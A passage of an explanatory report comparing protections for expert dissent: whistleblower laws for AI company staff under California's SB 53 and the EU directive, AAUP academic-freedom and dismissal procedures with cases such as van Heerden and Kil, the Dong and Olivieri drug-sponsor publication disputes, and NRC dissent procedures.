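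New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was therefore not in effect when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October 2026.

There has been little enforcement so far. California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not concern the company's treatment of staff. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI may show how a California court handles a dismissed employee's safety warnings. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report could show whether covered employees use the law, but it will not count concerns they raise only inside their companies.

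### People and concerns the laws leave out

SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill. This matters more as companies bring in outside evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic and Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI may see the same evidence as a covered employee, but they work for someone else. If a developer ended their access because they went to the attorney general, SB 53 would probably not protect them. The EU directive could protect them if their report concerned a breach of EU law.

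California and EU law give employees little protection for private conversations with outside researchers. SB 53 does not cover disclosures to researchers or journalists. The EU directive protects reports to authorities and some public disclosures, but a message from an OpenAI employee to an outside researcher such as Ryan Greenblatt would be neither. An employee in Europe could therefore have more legal protection for publishing a concern after the authorities had failed to act than for privately asking an outside expert whether the concern was justified.

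Technical disagreement is also hard to protect under both laws. In California, an evaluator who thinks a test was too easy has to connect her objection to a catastrophe or a violation. In Europe, she has to connect it to a breach of a rule, or at least to conduct that defeats the rule's purpose. Many important disagreements happen earlier, when nobody knows how dangerous the model is and the company is still deciding which tests to run.

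SB 53's threshold also excludes many serious harms. A model that encouraged ten people to kill themselves would not meet it, and neither would most of the problems that Google's researchers wrote about, such as bias and breaches of privacy. Other laws may apply to such harms, but an employee then has to find one that the company might have broken.

### The case for and against wider protection

Employees often have to decide whether to speak before they know whether the law protects them. A researcher cannot easily estimate whether a cyberattack would cause $800 million or $1.2 billion in damage, yet her protection could depend on the difference. The federal bill's sponsors argue that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures even to Congress. A broader and simpler test for protection would probably persuade more employees to speak.

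Even a law with gaps can help if staff know about it. Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomed its secure reporting channel and its requirement that workplaces display employees' rights.

Employers have reasonable arguments against broader legal protection. Disagreement is part of safety researchers' jobs, so a law that protected every technical objection would give nearly all of them a possible retaliation claim. A company dismissing a researcher for poor work might have to meet the same high standard of proof as a company trying to silence a critic. Managers might also discourage written objections to avoid creating evidence, which would make safety decisions worse.

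Authorities could receive more reports than their experts can assess. The EU directive partly deals with this by allowing member states to let authorities close minor or repetitive cases and handle serious ones first.

The need for secrecy is a good argument against a general right to publish, but a much weaker one against letting contractors report or covering smaller harms, because the information would still go to an authority. SB 53 already exempts employee reports from California's public records law. Legislators could also allow confidential reports to independent evaluators who had agreed to protect hazardous details and trade secrets. This would partly meet the Right to Warn signatories' request for an independent recipient.

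## How universities decide disputes over research and dismissal

US universities protect technical disagreement more directly than the whistleblowing laws in California and the European Union do. A professor who publishes an unwelcome finding does not have to connect it to a catastrophe or a breach of the law to be protected. Under the usual rules, a university that wants to dismiss her has to show a committee of other professors that she is unfit for her job.

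This protection is part of academic freedom, the freedom of university scholars to research, publish and teach, with their work judged by their peers rather than their employer. The rules come mainly from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a membership organisation founded in 1915. They are recommendations, so a professor can usually rely on them only if her university has put them in its own regulations or contracts. According to the AAUP's *What Is Censure?*, hundreds of colleges and universities have adopted provisions of its main statement of principles.

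### The argument for judgement by peers

In the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* (1915), a committee of professors explained why an employer should not judge its scholars' conclusions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A university that asks the public for support is a public trust. Its trustees do not own it in the way a manufacturer owns a factory.
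2. The public needs expert judgement, because legislators face technical problems that they cannot solve alone and students need teachers who tell them what they really think.
3. Expert judgement is useful only if people can trust that it is the expert's own. If trustees can dismiss a professor for her conclusions, the public has reason to doubt them.
4. Someone still has to deal with incompetent scholars, but trustees lack the training to recognise them and may have interests of their own.
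5. Other scholars should therefore decide whether a colleague's work meets professional standards.

The third step holds even if professors would never lie to keep their jobs. An economist who defends low taxes may have reached that view through careful research, but if her university dismisses economists who disagree, readers cannot tell whether she did. The committee compared professors to federal judges, whom the president appoints but may not instruct.

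The fourth step is easier to attack, because scholars have interests too. They may compete with a colleague for grants, or have built their careers on the theory she is criticising. But the argument works even if peers are not impartial, as long as they are better judges than the trustees. That is plausible when the question is whether an experiment was sound, but less so for ordinary misconduct. The committee accepted that trustees could judge habitual neglect of duties and grave moral offences.

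The first step limits the argument to certain institutions. The committee accepted that someone could found a college to promote a particular doctrine, but thought it should not present itself as impartial. A private company is even less like a public trust, although the third step might apply to any organisation that wants outsiders to believe its experts.

### Academic freedom and free speech

The 1915 committee claimed absolute freedom for the academic profession as a whole, not for each scholar, and protected only conclusions reached through competent, patient and sincere inquiry. A physicist may legally tell a crowd that he has built a perpetual-motion machine, but academic freedom does not require a journal to publish his paper or a physics department to give him tenure. The committee warned that if professors sheltered incompetent colleagues, people less qualified to judge would step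 in to remove them.

A professor accused of bad research has to defend her methods to people who understand them, and cannot simply reply that she has a right to her opinion.

Academic freedom also covers what professors say as citizens, even on subjects outside their field. A critical essay, *The AAUP's 1915 Declaration of Principles*, calls this protection a radical advance. The argument about expertise doesn't support it well, since a botanist has no special knowledge of foreign policy. A better justification is that if a university could punish the botanist for her politics, it could use them as an excuse to punish her for her research.

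The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, written with an association of colleges, entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they carry out their other duties. Teachers who do research for money need an understanding with the university, which matters when a drug company pays for a study.

### Tenure

Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for certain reasons. Under the 1940 Statement, these are adequate cause, retirement for age, and a financial emergency at the university. Full-time teachers should have this protection after no more than seven years on probation. The AAUP says the purpose of tenure is to protect freedom and to provide enough economic security to attract able people.

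The AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1957, last revised in 2023) require adequate cause for dismissal to relate directly and substantially to a person's fitness as a teacher or researcher. Under this standard, fabricating data could be grounds for dismissal, but embarrassing a donor could not.

### A contested dismissal, step by step

Suppose a tenured engineer publishes a study concluding that a local dam is likely to fail. The dam's owner gives a lot of money to her university, and the president wants to dismiss her for incompetent research.

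Under the recommended regulations, the university must first discuss a settlement with her. If they cannot agree, an elected faculty committee looks into the matter informally and may advise the president to drop it, though he can ignore the advice. To proceed, he must give her the charges in writing, in reasonable detail, at least 20 days before the hearing. "Incompetent research" would be too vague, but he could allege that she used the wrong figures for the strength of the concrete.

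While a dismissal case is pending, the university may suspend a professor only if her continued work threatens immediate harm to her or others. It must consult a faculty committee first and keep paying her. A suspension intended to be final counts as a dismissal. Otherwise, a university could keep a professor away from her work for years without proving anything.

An elected committee, separate from the one that made the informal inquiry, then hears the case. Members with a bias or an interest in the outcome must withdraw, and each side may remove up to two others without giving a reason. If the engineer's main scientific rival is on the committee, she can have him removed.

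The hearing resembles a trial. The engineer may bring a lawyer and an academic adviser, and both sides can question witnesses. The administration has to help the committee obtain documents and other evidence. Since the charge is incompetence, the committee must hear from qualified scholars, who may come from other universities. The engineer can have a free copy of the verbatim record.

The university has to prove its charge by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely true than not". The engineer does not have to prove that the dam is unsafe or that the president wanted to please a donor. A weak charge fails whatever the president's motive was. An employee who sues under California's SB 53, by contrast, has to start with evidence of why her employer dismissed her.

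The committee may rely only on the hearing record. The AAUP's *Statement on Procedural Standards in Faculty Dismissal Proceedings* (1958) recommends that it make an explicit finding on each charge. If the committee clears the engineer and the president disagrees, the president must give written reasons and let her respond before the case goes to the governing board. The board can overrule the committee only after sending the case back with specific objections and studying the committee's reconsideration.

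The board therefore makes the final decision. But the 1958 statement also recommends that the university disclose the committee's original decision when it announces the final one, so the public would find out if the board dismissed the engineer against her colleagues' judgement.

The procedure is slow enough that an incompetent engineer could go on teaching for months. The committee can recommend a lighter penalty than dismissal, which makes the procedure more useful when someone has done wrong but does not deserve to lose her career.

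### A president overrules the committee

San José State University in California charged Sang Hea Kil, a tenured professor of justice studies, with unprofessional conduct during pro-Palestinian protests in 2024. A faculty hearing committee found that she had broken the university's rules on protests in two of three incidents. The committee imposed no penalty because it thought the university had made a "meager case" for dismissal. *A Big Win for Academic Freedom* (Reichman, 2026) reports that the president dismissed her anyway in November 2025. Reichman testified for Kil as an expert witness, so his account is not neutral, but he quotes the later ruling at length.

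Kil appealed to an arbitrator, who held five days of hearings. The arbitrator agreed that her conduct justified discipline, but found dismissal excessive. He compared her case with recent ones at other campuses of the same university system, including one in which a professor who had pushed barricades into police officers received a one-month suspension. In June 2026 he ordered the university to reinstate Kil with any back pay it owed her.

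Kil's union contract with the university gave her the right to an arbitrator. Under the AAUP's recommendations, the final decision would have belonged to the governing board. The faculty committee reached almost the same conclusion as the arbitrator, but the president could reject only the committee's decision. Even so, Kil was out of work for nearly seven months.

### The levee researcher at Louisiana State University

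Unlike Kil's case, Ivor van Heerden's was about a research finding. He was deputy director of a hurricane research centre at Louisiana State University (LSU). After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers said that water had flowed over the levees. Van Heerden and his colleagues suspected that the levees had broken, because they found debris lines below the tops of some levees and no erosion from overflowing water behind some of the walls. Other official investigations later supported them, and the Corps accepted responsibility in 2006.

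The AAUP's investigation of LSU, *Academic Freedom and Tenure*, quotes an email that a vice provost sent to two colleagues as word of the findings spread around campus: "we must get him on the team and have him change his story". The quoted passage gives no scientific reason for the change.

LSU decided in 2009 not to reappoint van Heerden. The AAUP concluded that the university had violated his academic freedom and denied him due process, Fox News reported.

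Van Heerden had worked at LSU since 1992, but his research post did not count towards tenure, so he was in a much weaker position than the engineer with the dam. Under the AAUP's regulations, an untenured professor whose appointment is not renewed has to allege and prove that the decision violated academic freedom. If he presents a plausible initial case, the people who made the decision must produce evidence to support it, but the burden of proof stays with him.

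His job description assigned 30 percent of his time to research and the rest to work such as running programmes and advising government agencies. His department chair rated him on research alone, believing that a research title required it. The chair had done this before Katrina, so it is not good evidence of retaliation. But the AAUP considered the dispute over his job description pivotal, and it shows how an employer could make a valuable researcher look inadequate by assessing only part of the job.

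Van Heerden sued. LSU argued that his comments on the levees were part of his job and so were not protected by the constitutional right to free speech. According to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, the court rejected this partly because LSU had warned him not to speak to the media, which meant he was acting outside his job when he did. On that reasoning, LSU might have had a stronger defence if it had encouraged him to speak. Free speech law is a poor substitute for academic freedom when the dispute is over an expert's work. LSU eventually settled out of court.

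Most US faculty now lack tenure, as van Heerden did. The AAUP thinks they should receive a full hearing if a university dismisses them before their appointments end. However, a university can often avoid a hearing by waiting for the appointment to expire.

### Peers who enforce orthodoxy

Colleagues have the most power over a scholar before she gets tenure, when she is most likely to need their approval for an unusual idea. If her department turns her down, a faculty committee can check whether it considered her work properly. Under the AAUP's rules, the committee may not substitute its own opinion of the work for the department's, so the decision will usually stand even if the department sincerely mistook a good new theory for nonsense.

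The 1915 committee also refused to protect "uncritical and intemperate partisanship". A majority can easily see such partisanship in a minority that keeps objecting. The AAUP has since acknowledged that most of a faculty may support or go along with acts that nobody should tolerate.

Some dismissal rules reduce this danger. Bringing in scholars from other universities helps if the hostility is local, but less if the whole field shares the same mistaken view. It is hard to know how often peers punish unorthodox work. The AAUP investigates administrations rather than departments, so its cases are more likely to involve a president who ignored the faculty than a faculty that was wrong.

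### Universities that break or avoid the rules

Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania suspended Maura Finkelstein, a tenured anthropologist, in January 2024 after she reposted an Instagram statement that called for shaming Zionists and making them feel uncomfortable. The college handled the case under its anti-discrimination policy instead of its dismissal procedure. Outside investigators concluded that the post encouraged discriminatory behaviour but was not harassment, according to the AAUP's *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (2025). A panel of two staff members and one professor then found that the post was harassment and recommended dismissal.

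Muhlenberg College dismissed Finkelstein in May 2024, before any hearing by an elected faculty committee, which the AAUP considers essential. A faculty committee later reviewed the case and found unanimously in January 2025 that the college had not proved it, even by the lower standard of "more likely than not". The president replied that Finkelstein's conduct could be viewed as flagrant disregard of college rules, but took no further action because Finkelstein had resigned as part of a settlement. The college said the AAUP's report contained factual errors and unfounded conclusions.

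A college with two procedures can choose the one that gives the accused less protection. Muhlenberg could have used its anti-discrimination policy to establish the facts and still let elected faculty hear the case before it dismissed the professor. It may have believed it had to use that policy because the US Department of Education had opened an investigation of the college.

A university can also suspend someone for more than a year without reaching a decision. In May 2025 the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley suspended Clyde Barrow, a political scientist who had often criticised its leaders. He waited four months for a report setting out the allegations, according to FIRE's *Texas university keeps professor on suspension for over a year*. The report recommended discipline that could include dismissal. A year later he was still suspended with pay and had received no decision, so he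 had no finding to challenge. Whitford (2026) reported in *Texas Professor Suspended for 16 Months Without Recourse* that Barrow believes the university is punishing him for his criticism. FIRE, which pays for his lawyer, was told in reply that the university was following its internal processes.

Even full tenure does not protect professors if the university closes their department. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln cut four departments, including statistics, to help save $27.5 million. Higher Ed Dive's *Faculty group wants to block UNL’s attempted return to AAU* reported that the university's governing board approved ending the jobs of 58 faculty members, most of them tenured, according to the AAUP's president. The university said it had followed established processes and was responding to enrolment and financial pressures. There is no sign that it was targeting anyone's research, but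 a university that wanted to remove a troublesome group could use the same method. The AAUP tries to prevent this by giving faculty the main say in whether a closure makes educational sense.

State governments can weaken the faculty bodies that these procedures depend on. Texas's SB 37 limits faculty senates and gives governing boards more control over what universities teach. The AAUP began an inquiry into the state's public universities in June 2026, according to KERA News' *‘What happens in Texas does not stay in Texas’* (2026). The AAUP proposed in 1915 that faculty senates could choose the committees that hear dismissal cases, but a senate with little independence would be a poor choice for that role.

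### Censure as enforcement

Since 1930 the AAUP has published the names of administrations that seriously violate its principles. It cannot fine a university or order it to rehire anyone. The AAUP's staff first try to settle the case. If they fail, the AAUP can send a committee of professors with no previous involvement to visit the university and write a report. The administration and the professor can comment on the draft before publication, and the AAUP's governing council then votes on whether to censure the administration.

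This process is not fully independent, because an organisation of professors writes the rules, investigates the alleged breach and decides the outcome. But the organisation publishes its evidence and reasoning, so a university can dispute them in public, as Muhlenberg did.

Censure applies to the administration and governing board, not to the faculty. The AAUP urges its members to ask about conditions at a censured university before accepting a job there, but it does not tell them to refuse. In July 2026 the AAUP's *Censure List* contained 59 administrations. One had been there since 1969, so some universities can evidently tolerate censure for decades.

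Censure may have more effect when other organisations take notice. Louisiana State University (LSU) had to respond to reviewers for its accreditation, the certification US universities need to access federal student aid. The reviewers pointed out that LSU had written policies on academic freedom, but had settled a prominent case and was still under censure.

Some universities change their rules after the AAUP censures them. The AAUP censured four New Orleans universities in 2007 over their conduct after Katrina and had removed all four from its censure list by 2011, according to its *Investigation in Louisiana*. One of them, the University of New Orleans, had significantly revised its policies a few months before its removal. Censure is less help to the person whose case led to it. The AAUP censured LSU about three years after the university decided not to reappoint van Heerden, and it censured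 Muhlenberg after Finkelstein had resigned.

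## Drug company sponsors and the right to publish: the Dong and Olivieri cases

A university's promise of academic freedom protects a professor much less if she has signed a contract that lets a company decide whether she may publish. In the 1990s, two drug companies tried to stop university researchers from reporting unwelcome results about their products. Both researchers had signed contracts that gave the companies some control over the data.

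### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone pill for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, helped by its manufacturer's claims that competing pills were not equivalent. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to run a study that would prove those claims. Dong had recently published a letter that favoured two brands, one of them Synthroid. According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, both sides expected the study to favour Synthroid.

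Dong's team compared Synthroid with another brand and two generic versions. The 24 patients took all four products in random order, each for at least six weeks. The main researchers and the statisticians did not know which product each patient was taking. The team measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high the level rose and how quickly it peaked.

The results were ready at the end of 1990. The four products were bioequivalent by the general criteria of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), meaning the body absorbed them in similar amounts and at similar speeds. The team calculated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year.

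Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Its representatives had visited about three times a year to check the work, but they now alleged scores of flaws, including a failure to carry out procedures the agreed plan had never required. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. When the university asked for specific allegations of ethical breaches to investigate, Boots did not respond.

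### The clause that blocked the paper

JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before that date. Under the contract she had signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. The University of California forbade such clauses, but until 1993 it did not generally require a central office to check contracts. Dong had assumed the wording was routine.

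A university lawyer had earlier told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, reasoning that the company had known it was hiring researchers with a duty to publish and that a veto was incompatible with the university's rules. By 1995 the university had a new lawyer and faced a larger risk, because Boots was about to sell its drug business and bad news about Synthroid could lower the price. The university decided that the contract overrode any right to publish. It told the researchers that it would not defend them if Boots sued, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported.

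The university could have asked a judge to rule on the clause before anyone published. The researchers turned this down because they expected a long court battle and still feared having to defend themselves alone afterwards. Rennie thinks Boots would probably not have sued a university that stood by its staff, because of the bad publicity. He may be right, but the university would have risked a large sum by relying on that.

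The German company BASF bought the business in March 1995 and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. That year, company employees published an analysis of Dong's data, without acknowledging her team, in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. After correcting for the patients' baseline hormone levels, they concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. Dong's team thought the correction was inappropriate, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone. Experts can disagree about such a correction, but only the company had been free to publish its analysis.

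The Wall Street Journal made the story public in April 1996. That November the FDA concluded that Knoll had broken the law in promoting Synthroid and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll then agreed not to block the paper, although it still disputed the paper's conclusions. JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, more than six years after the study ended. In August Knoll agreed to pay $135 million to settle more than 60 class actions over the suppressed research, as Grace reported in *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users* (1997).

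Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, so he was defending his own journal's decision as well as Dong. He admitted the study was not perfect. Average levels of thyrotropin, the important long-term measure, were similar for all four products, but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone changing pills. JAMA printed Knoll's objections in the same issue as the paper, where doctors could compare them with the evidence.

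Knoll also had influence over people who had not signed its contract. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60 percent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking the company to allow publication. The paper's senior author missed the meeting, partly because the clause forbade him to discuss the study.

### Nancy Olivieri's deferiprone trials

Suppressing Dong's study mainly cost patients and insurers money. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and a professor at the University of Toronto, thought her patients' health was at risk.

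The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) appointed three professors to investigate Olivieri's case. Their findings appear in CAUT's *The Olivieri Report* (2001). CAUT had already helped Olivieri in the dispute, so it was not a neutral sponsor. But the professors worked without pay, insisted on measures to protect their independence, and criticised CAUT for helping her too late.

People with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, may need regular transfusions. These leave iron in the body, and the iron can damage the liver and heart. The standard drug for removing the iron, deferoxamine, is burdensome to take, and Olivieri was testing a pill called deferiprone. The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials in Toronto. One compared deferiprone with deferoxamine in patients assigned at random, and the other followed patients who had been taking deferiprone for years.

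In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the long-term trial that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this and saw no need to tell the patients, but the chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed Olivieri to revise the information that patients received. She submitted new forms on 20 May. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

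Apotex sent Olivieri about one warning a month for a year, several of them meant to deter her from informing regulators or other scientists. In one, the company complained that her claims might affect the drug's "commercial viability". A doctors' legal defence association eventually agreed to support her, and she reported the risk to the Canadian regulator in August 1996 and to a scientific meeting that December. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that deferiprone might worsen scarring of the liver, and told her patients and the regulator despite further warnings.

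Apotex's legal position was weaker than it seemed. The contract for the randomised trial let the company keep data confidential for a year after the trial ended, but the contract for the long-term trial, in which Olivieri found both risks, had no confidentiality clause. According to the inquiry, nobody recognised the importance of this at the time, and her lawyers did not use it when they defended her plan to publish.

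### The hospital and the university

The inquiry found that neither the hospital nor the university effectively supported Olivieri until early 1999. The dean of medicine did ask Apotex to stop threatening her, and he persuaded it to resume supplying deferiprone to patients who seemed to benefit. But Apotex continued its warnings, and the university took no stronger action.

During the dispute the university was also negotiating a donation from Apotex, and in 1998 the two agreed in principle on $30 million for the university and its teaching hospitals. The following year, at Apotex's request, the university's president wrote to the prime minister to oppose a change in drug patent rules, and later apologised. The university had a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Apotex, though this doesn't prove that it held back because of the money.

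In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri from her post as a programme director without letting her answer its charges. It also ordered her and three of her supporters not to discuss their concerns publicly. The hospital reversed both decisions within three weeks, after the university's president and others intervened. Gideon Koren, who had run the trials with Olivieri, had been sending anonymous letters attacking her and her supporters. He denied it until DNA evidence identified him, and the hospital and university disciplined him in 2000.

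### What the inquiries found

The hospital had commissioned its own review from Arnold Naimark, a former university president. Olivieri declined to take part because she and the hospital could not agree on the terms. In December 1998, Naimark concluded that she had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board promptly. The CAUT inquiry found that she had no duty to report it to the board, because Apotex had ended the trials by then and the patients were receiving deferiprone as treatment, which was outside the board's authority. Naimark had not known about the separate contract for the long-term trial.

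Naimark and his two colleagues defended their review in December 2001. Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002) argued in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* that this defence effectively conceded the point about Olivieri's reporting duty. They were the three members of the CAUT inquiry, so they were judging a criticism of their own work.

A decision by the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates the province's doctors, is better evidence. The hospital had complained to the college that Olivieri was slow to take patients off deferiprone and that she had ordered liver biopsies for research rather than treatment. The college consulted a panel of experts, found no reason to act against her, and called her advice on the biopsies "commendable". The college was judging her conduct, so it did not need to decide whether deferiprone scars the liver.

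Olivieri's critics were right on some points, and had reasonable grounds on others:

- The CAUT inquiry thought that she should have refused the confidentiality clause. She had also signed a consulting contract for a deferiprone trial abroad with a three-year clause, which broke university policy.
- Apotex had a contractual right to end both Toronto trials at any time.
- Four experts whom Apotex consulted in July 1996 favoured its reading of the data. Two of them later cast doubt on that conclusion, one because Apotex had not given the panel up-to-date data. The panel also urged Apotex to restart the trials, which it refused to do.
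- Apotex reported that doctors at its other trial sites had read her findings and did not think they needed to notify their own ethics boards. None of those doctors had patients who had taken deferiprone for as long as hers.

Later evidence mostly supports her concern about effectiveness. The FDA declined to approve deferiprone as a first-choice treatment in 2009, and in 2011 approved it only for patients in whom other drugs had failed. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie, 2019) examined the records of patients at a Toronto clinic. Average liver iron rose from 10 to 18 milligrams per gram in patients taking deferiprone alone, and fell from 11 to 6 in those taking a newer pill, deferasirox. However, the proportion of patients with raised heart iron did not differ significantly between the two groups. Doctors had chosen each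 patient's drug, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two of the three authors had also been on the same side of the original dispute.

The CAUT inquiry thought Olivieri had a duty to warn patients whether or not she was right. A researcher who reasonably believes she has found a risk must tell the people in the trial, because otherwise their consent to continue is not informed.

### A time limit instead of a veto

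Universities can let a sponsor see a paper before publication without letting it decide whether the paper appears. The sponsor might find a mistake, or need time to apply for a patent before the paper makes an invention public. The contracts in the two cases varied widely:

| Agreement | Delay the company could impose |
|---|---|
| Dong's contract with Flint | Unlimited |
| University of California policy | 30 days to comment, and 60 more if someone is filing for a patent |
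| Olivieri's randomised trial | Until one year after the trial ended |
| Olivieri's consulting contract | Until three years after termination |
| Olivieri's long-term trial | No confidentiality clause |

Suppose a contract gives the sponsor 60 days to comment on a draft, and another 60 days if it wants to file for a patent. A researcher sends the draft on 1 March 2027. On 20 April the sponsor replies with 18 objections. She corrects the one real mistake they identify and rejects the other 17 objections. The review period ends on 30 April, and she can submit the paper to a journal on 1 May even if the sponsor is not satisfied. If the sponsor had asked for time to file a patent, the period would have ended on 29 June. Under the University of California's limits, it would have ended on 31 March, or on 30 May with the extra time for a patent filing.

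A careful contract would also state that a revised draft does not restart the 60-day period. Otherwise, a sponsor could keep raising objections, as Boots did for four years, and claim another 60 days each time the researcher answered them.

Even 60 days could be too long if patients are in danger. The CAUT inquiry recommended that contracts expressly allow researchers to tell patients, other doctors, ethics boards, regulators and the scientific community about any risk they reasonably suspect, including the risk that a drug doesn't work. Sponsors could still keep details such as how to make the drug confidential. The inquiry also recommended that ethics boards check contracts as well as research plans, since the Toronto board had approved the randomised trial without reading its contract. In 2001 the University of Toronto announced that it and its hospitals would no longer allow confidentiality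 clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks.

### How often sponsors keep control

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues examined the plans for 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003 (*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, 2016). Of the 456 plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to reject or at least review papers. The wording was often too ambiguous to tell a veto from a harmless right to comment, so the study does not show how many companies could have blocked a paper.

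A smaller Danish study shows more clearly what sponsors could do. In *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained documents for 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Sponsors could delay publication in 21 of them, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments. This could amount to a veto, because a sponsor could demand that they remove the main finding. None of the consent documents told patients about these restrictions. The sample is small and more than a decade old, so current contracts may be less restrictive.

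Researchers themselves also delay results. Rennie cites a survey in which almost 20 percent of 2,100 life scientists had held back results for more than six months. Of those, 28 percent had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results, but the survey could not show whether they were unwelcome to the scientist or to a sponsor.

### Journals and access to data

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their ability to analyse the data, interpret the results and submit a paper. Journal editors may decline to consider a paper if the sponsor has claimed control over the right to publish.

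A right to publish is of limited use to someone who has seen only part of the evidence. In a trial at 30 hospitals, a doctor who has only her own patients' results cannot check the sponsor's overall conclusion. The sponsor owned the data in 19 of the 32 Danish trials that companies fully sponsored, and ownership was unclear in the other 13.

Editors also depend on authors to describe their contracts accurately. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors suggested they had been free to publish, but the plans for 18 of the trials contained restrictions. An editor who asked for the contract could discover such restrictions before publication.

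### Trial registration and compulsory results

A journal can do little about a paper that nobody submits. Trial registration addresses this by requiring researchers to enter a trial's design and main measurements in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins, so that outsiders can see that the trial took place and ask for its results. Journals that follow the editors' committee have required registration for publication since 2005.

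US law goes further for many trials of drugs and medical devices. A 2007 statute normally requires the organisation responsible for a trial to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, although it can often wait longer if the product is not yet approved. A contract cannot remove this duty. If a similar rule had covered Dong's study, the results would have been due around the end of 1991.

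These rules work only if researchers and sponsors follow them and outsiders can match each trial to its register entry. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not find 794 of 1,401 approved Danish trials in the public registers, partly because the ethics committees' website gave too little information to search with.

Kasenda and colleagues found full journal articles for only 60 percent of their 647 trials about a decade after approval. The proportion was the same whether a company or the researchers had formal responsibility, so many results would probably remain unpublished even if sponsor vetoes were banned.

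## Formal technical dissent at the US nuclear regulator and NASA

Publication rights and trial registers help outsiders learn about a result after a study ends, but an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe needs an answer while her employer can still act on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and NASA, the US space agency, both have formal procedures for experts who disagree with a decision, even if nobody has broken a rule.

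NRC staff can use non-concurrence to object to a draft, and a Differing Professional Opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, but staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC wrote detailed rules for the procedures in 2020 and 2023, and revised them in March 2026 to make both much faster.

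### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff involved sign it to show they concur. For example, ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*.

The NRC (2020) allows an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft to refuse to concur, but does not allow contractors to do so. The employee normally has to try informal discussion first, and then files a form with their reasons and any proposed alternatives.

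A senior manager, normally one level above the person who will sign the document, oversees the response. The manager appoints a coordinator, who agrees on a summary of the dispute with the employee. If the employee asks for a written evaluation, it must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the decision and must give reasons even if the NRC changes nothing.

Everyone on the sign-off list then receives the draft again, with the objection and the response. Colleagues who had already agreed may withdraw their agreement. This is probably the most useful step, because a reviewer who missed a problem the first time gets another chance to consider it.

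The employee cannot veto the document and must still do any work on it that her managers assign. But the NRC normally has to finish evaluating her objection before it issues the document, and managers should not hold her responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, her form goes with it.

### Challenging an established position

The NRC (2023) allows employees and contractors to file a Differing Professional Opinion. The filer describes the agency's position, her own view and the likely consequences if the agency ignores her view. She also rates how urgent, complex and important for safety the issue is, and can propose members for the review panel.

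The panel normally has three members, including one from the dissenting employee's list of candidates if she provided a list. Its chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over her, and the NRC tries to leave out people who helped form the disputed position. The panel can consult experts from outside the agency.

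Panel members are supposed to judge the technical issue without considering the filer's qualifications or possible motives, unlike in a university's faculty hearing on a dismissal.

The 2023 directive set these goals:

| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the opinion | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel writes its report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

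The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may be reluctant to admit that the office made a mistake. However, the director must give the filer written reasons, and the filer should also receive the panel's report. If the director rejects the panel's advice, the filer can then see where the two differ.

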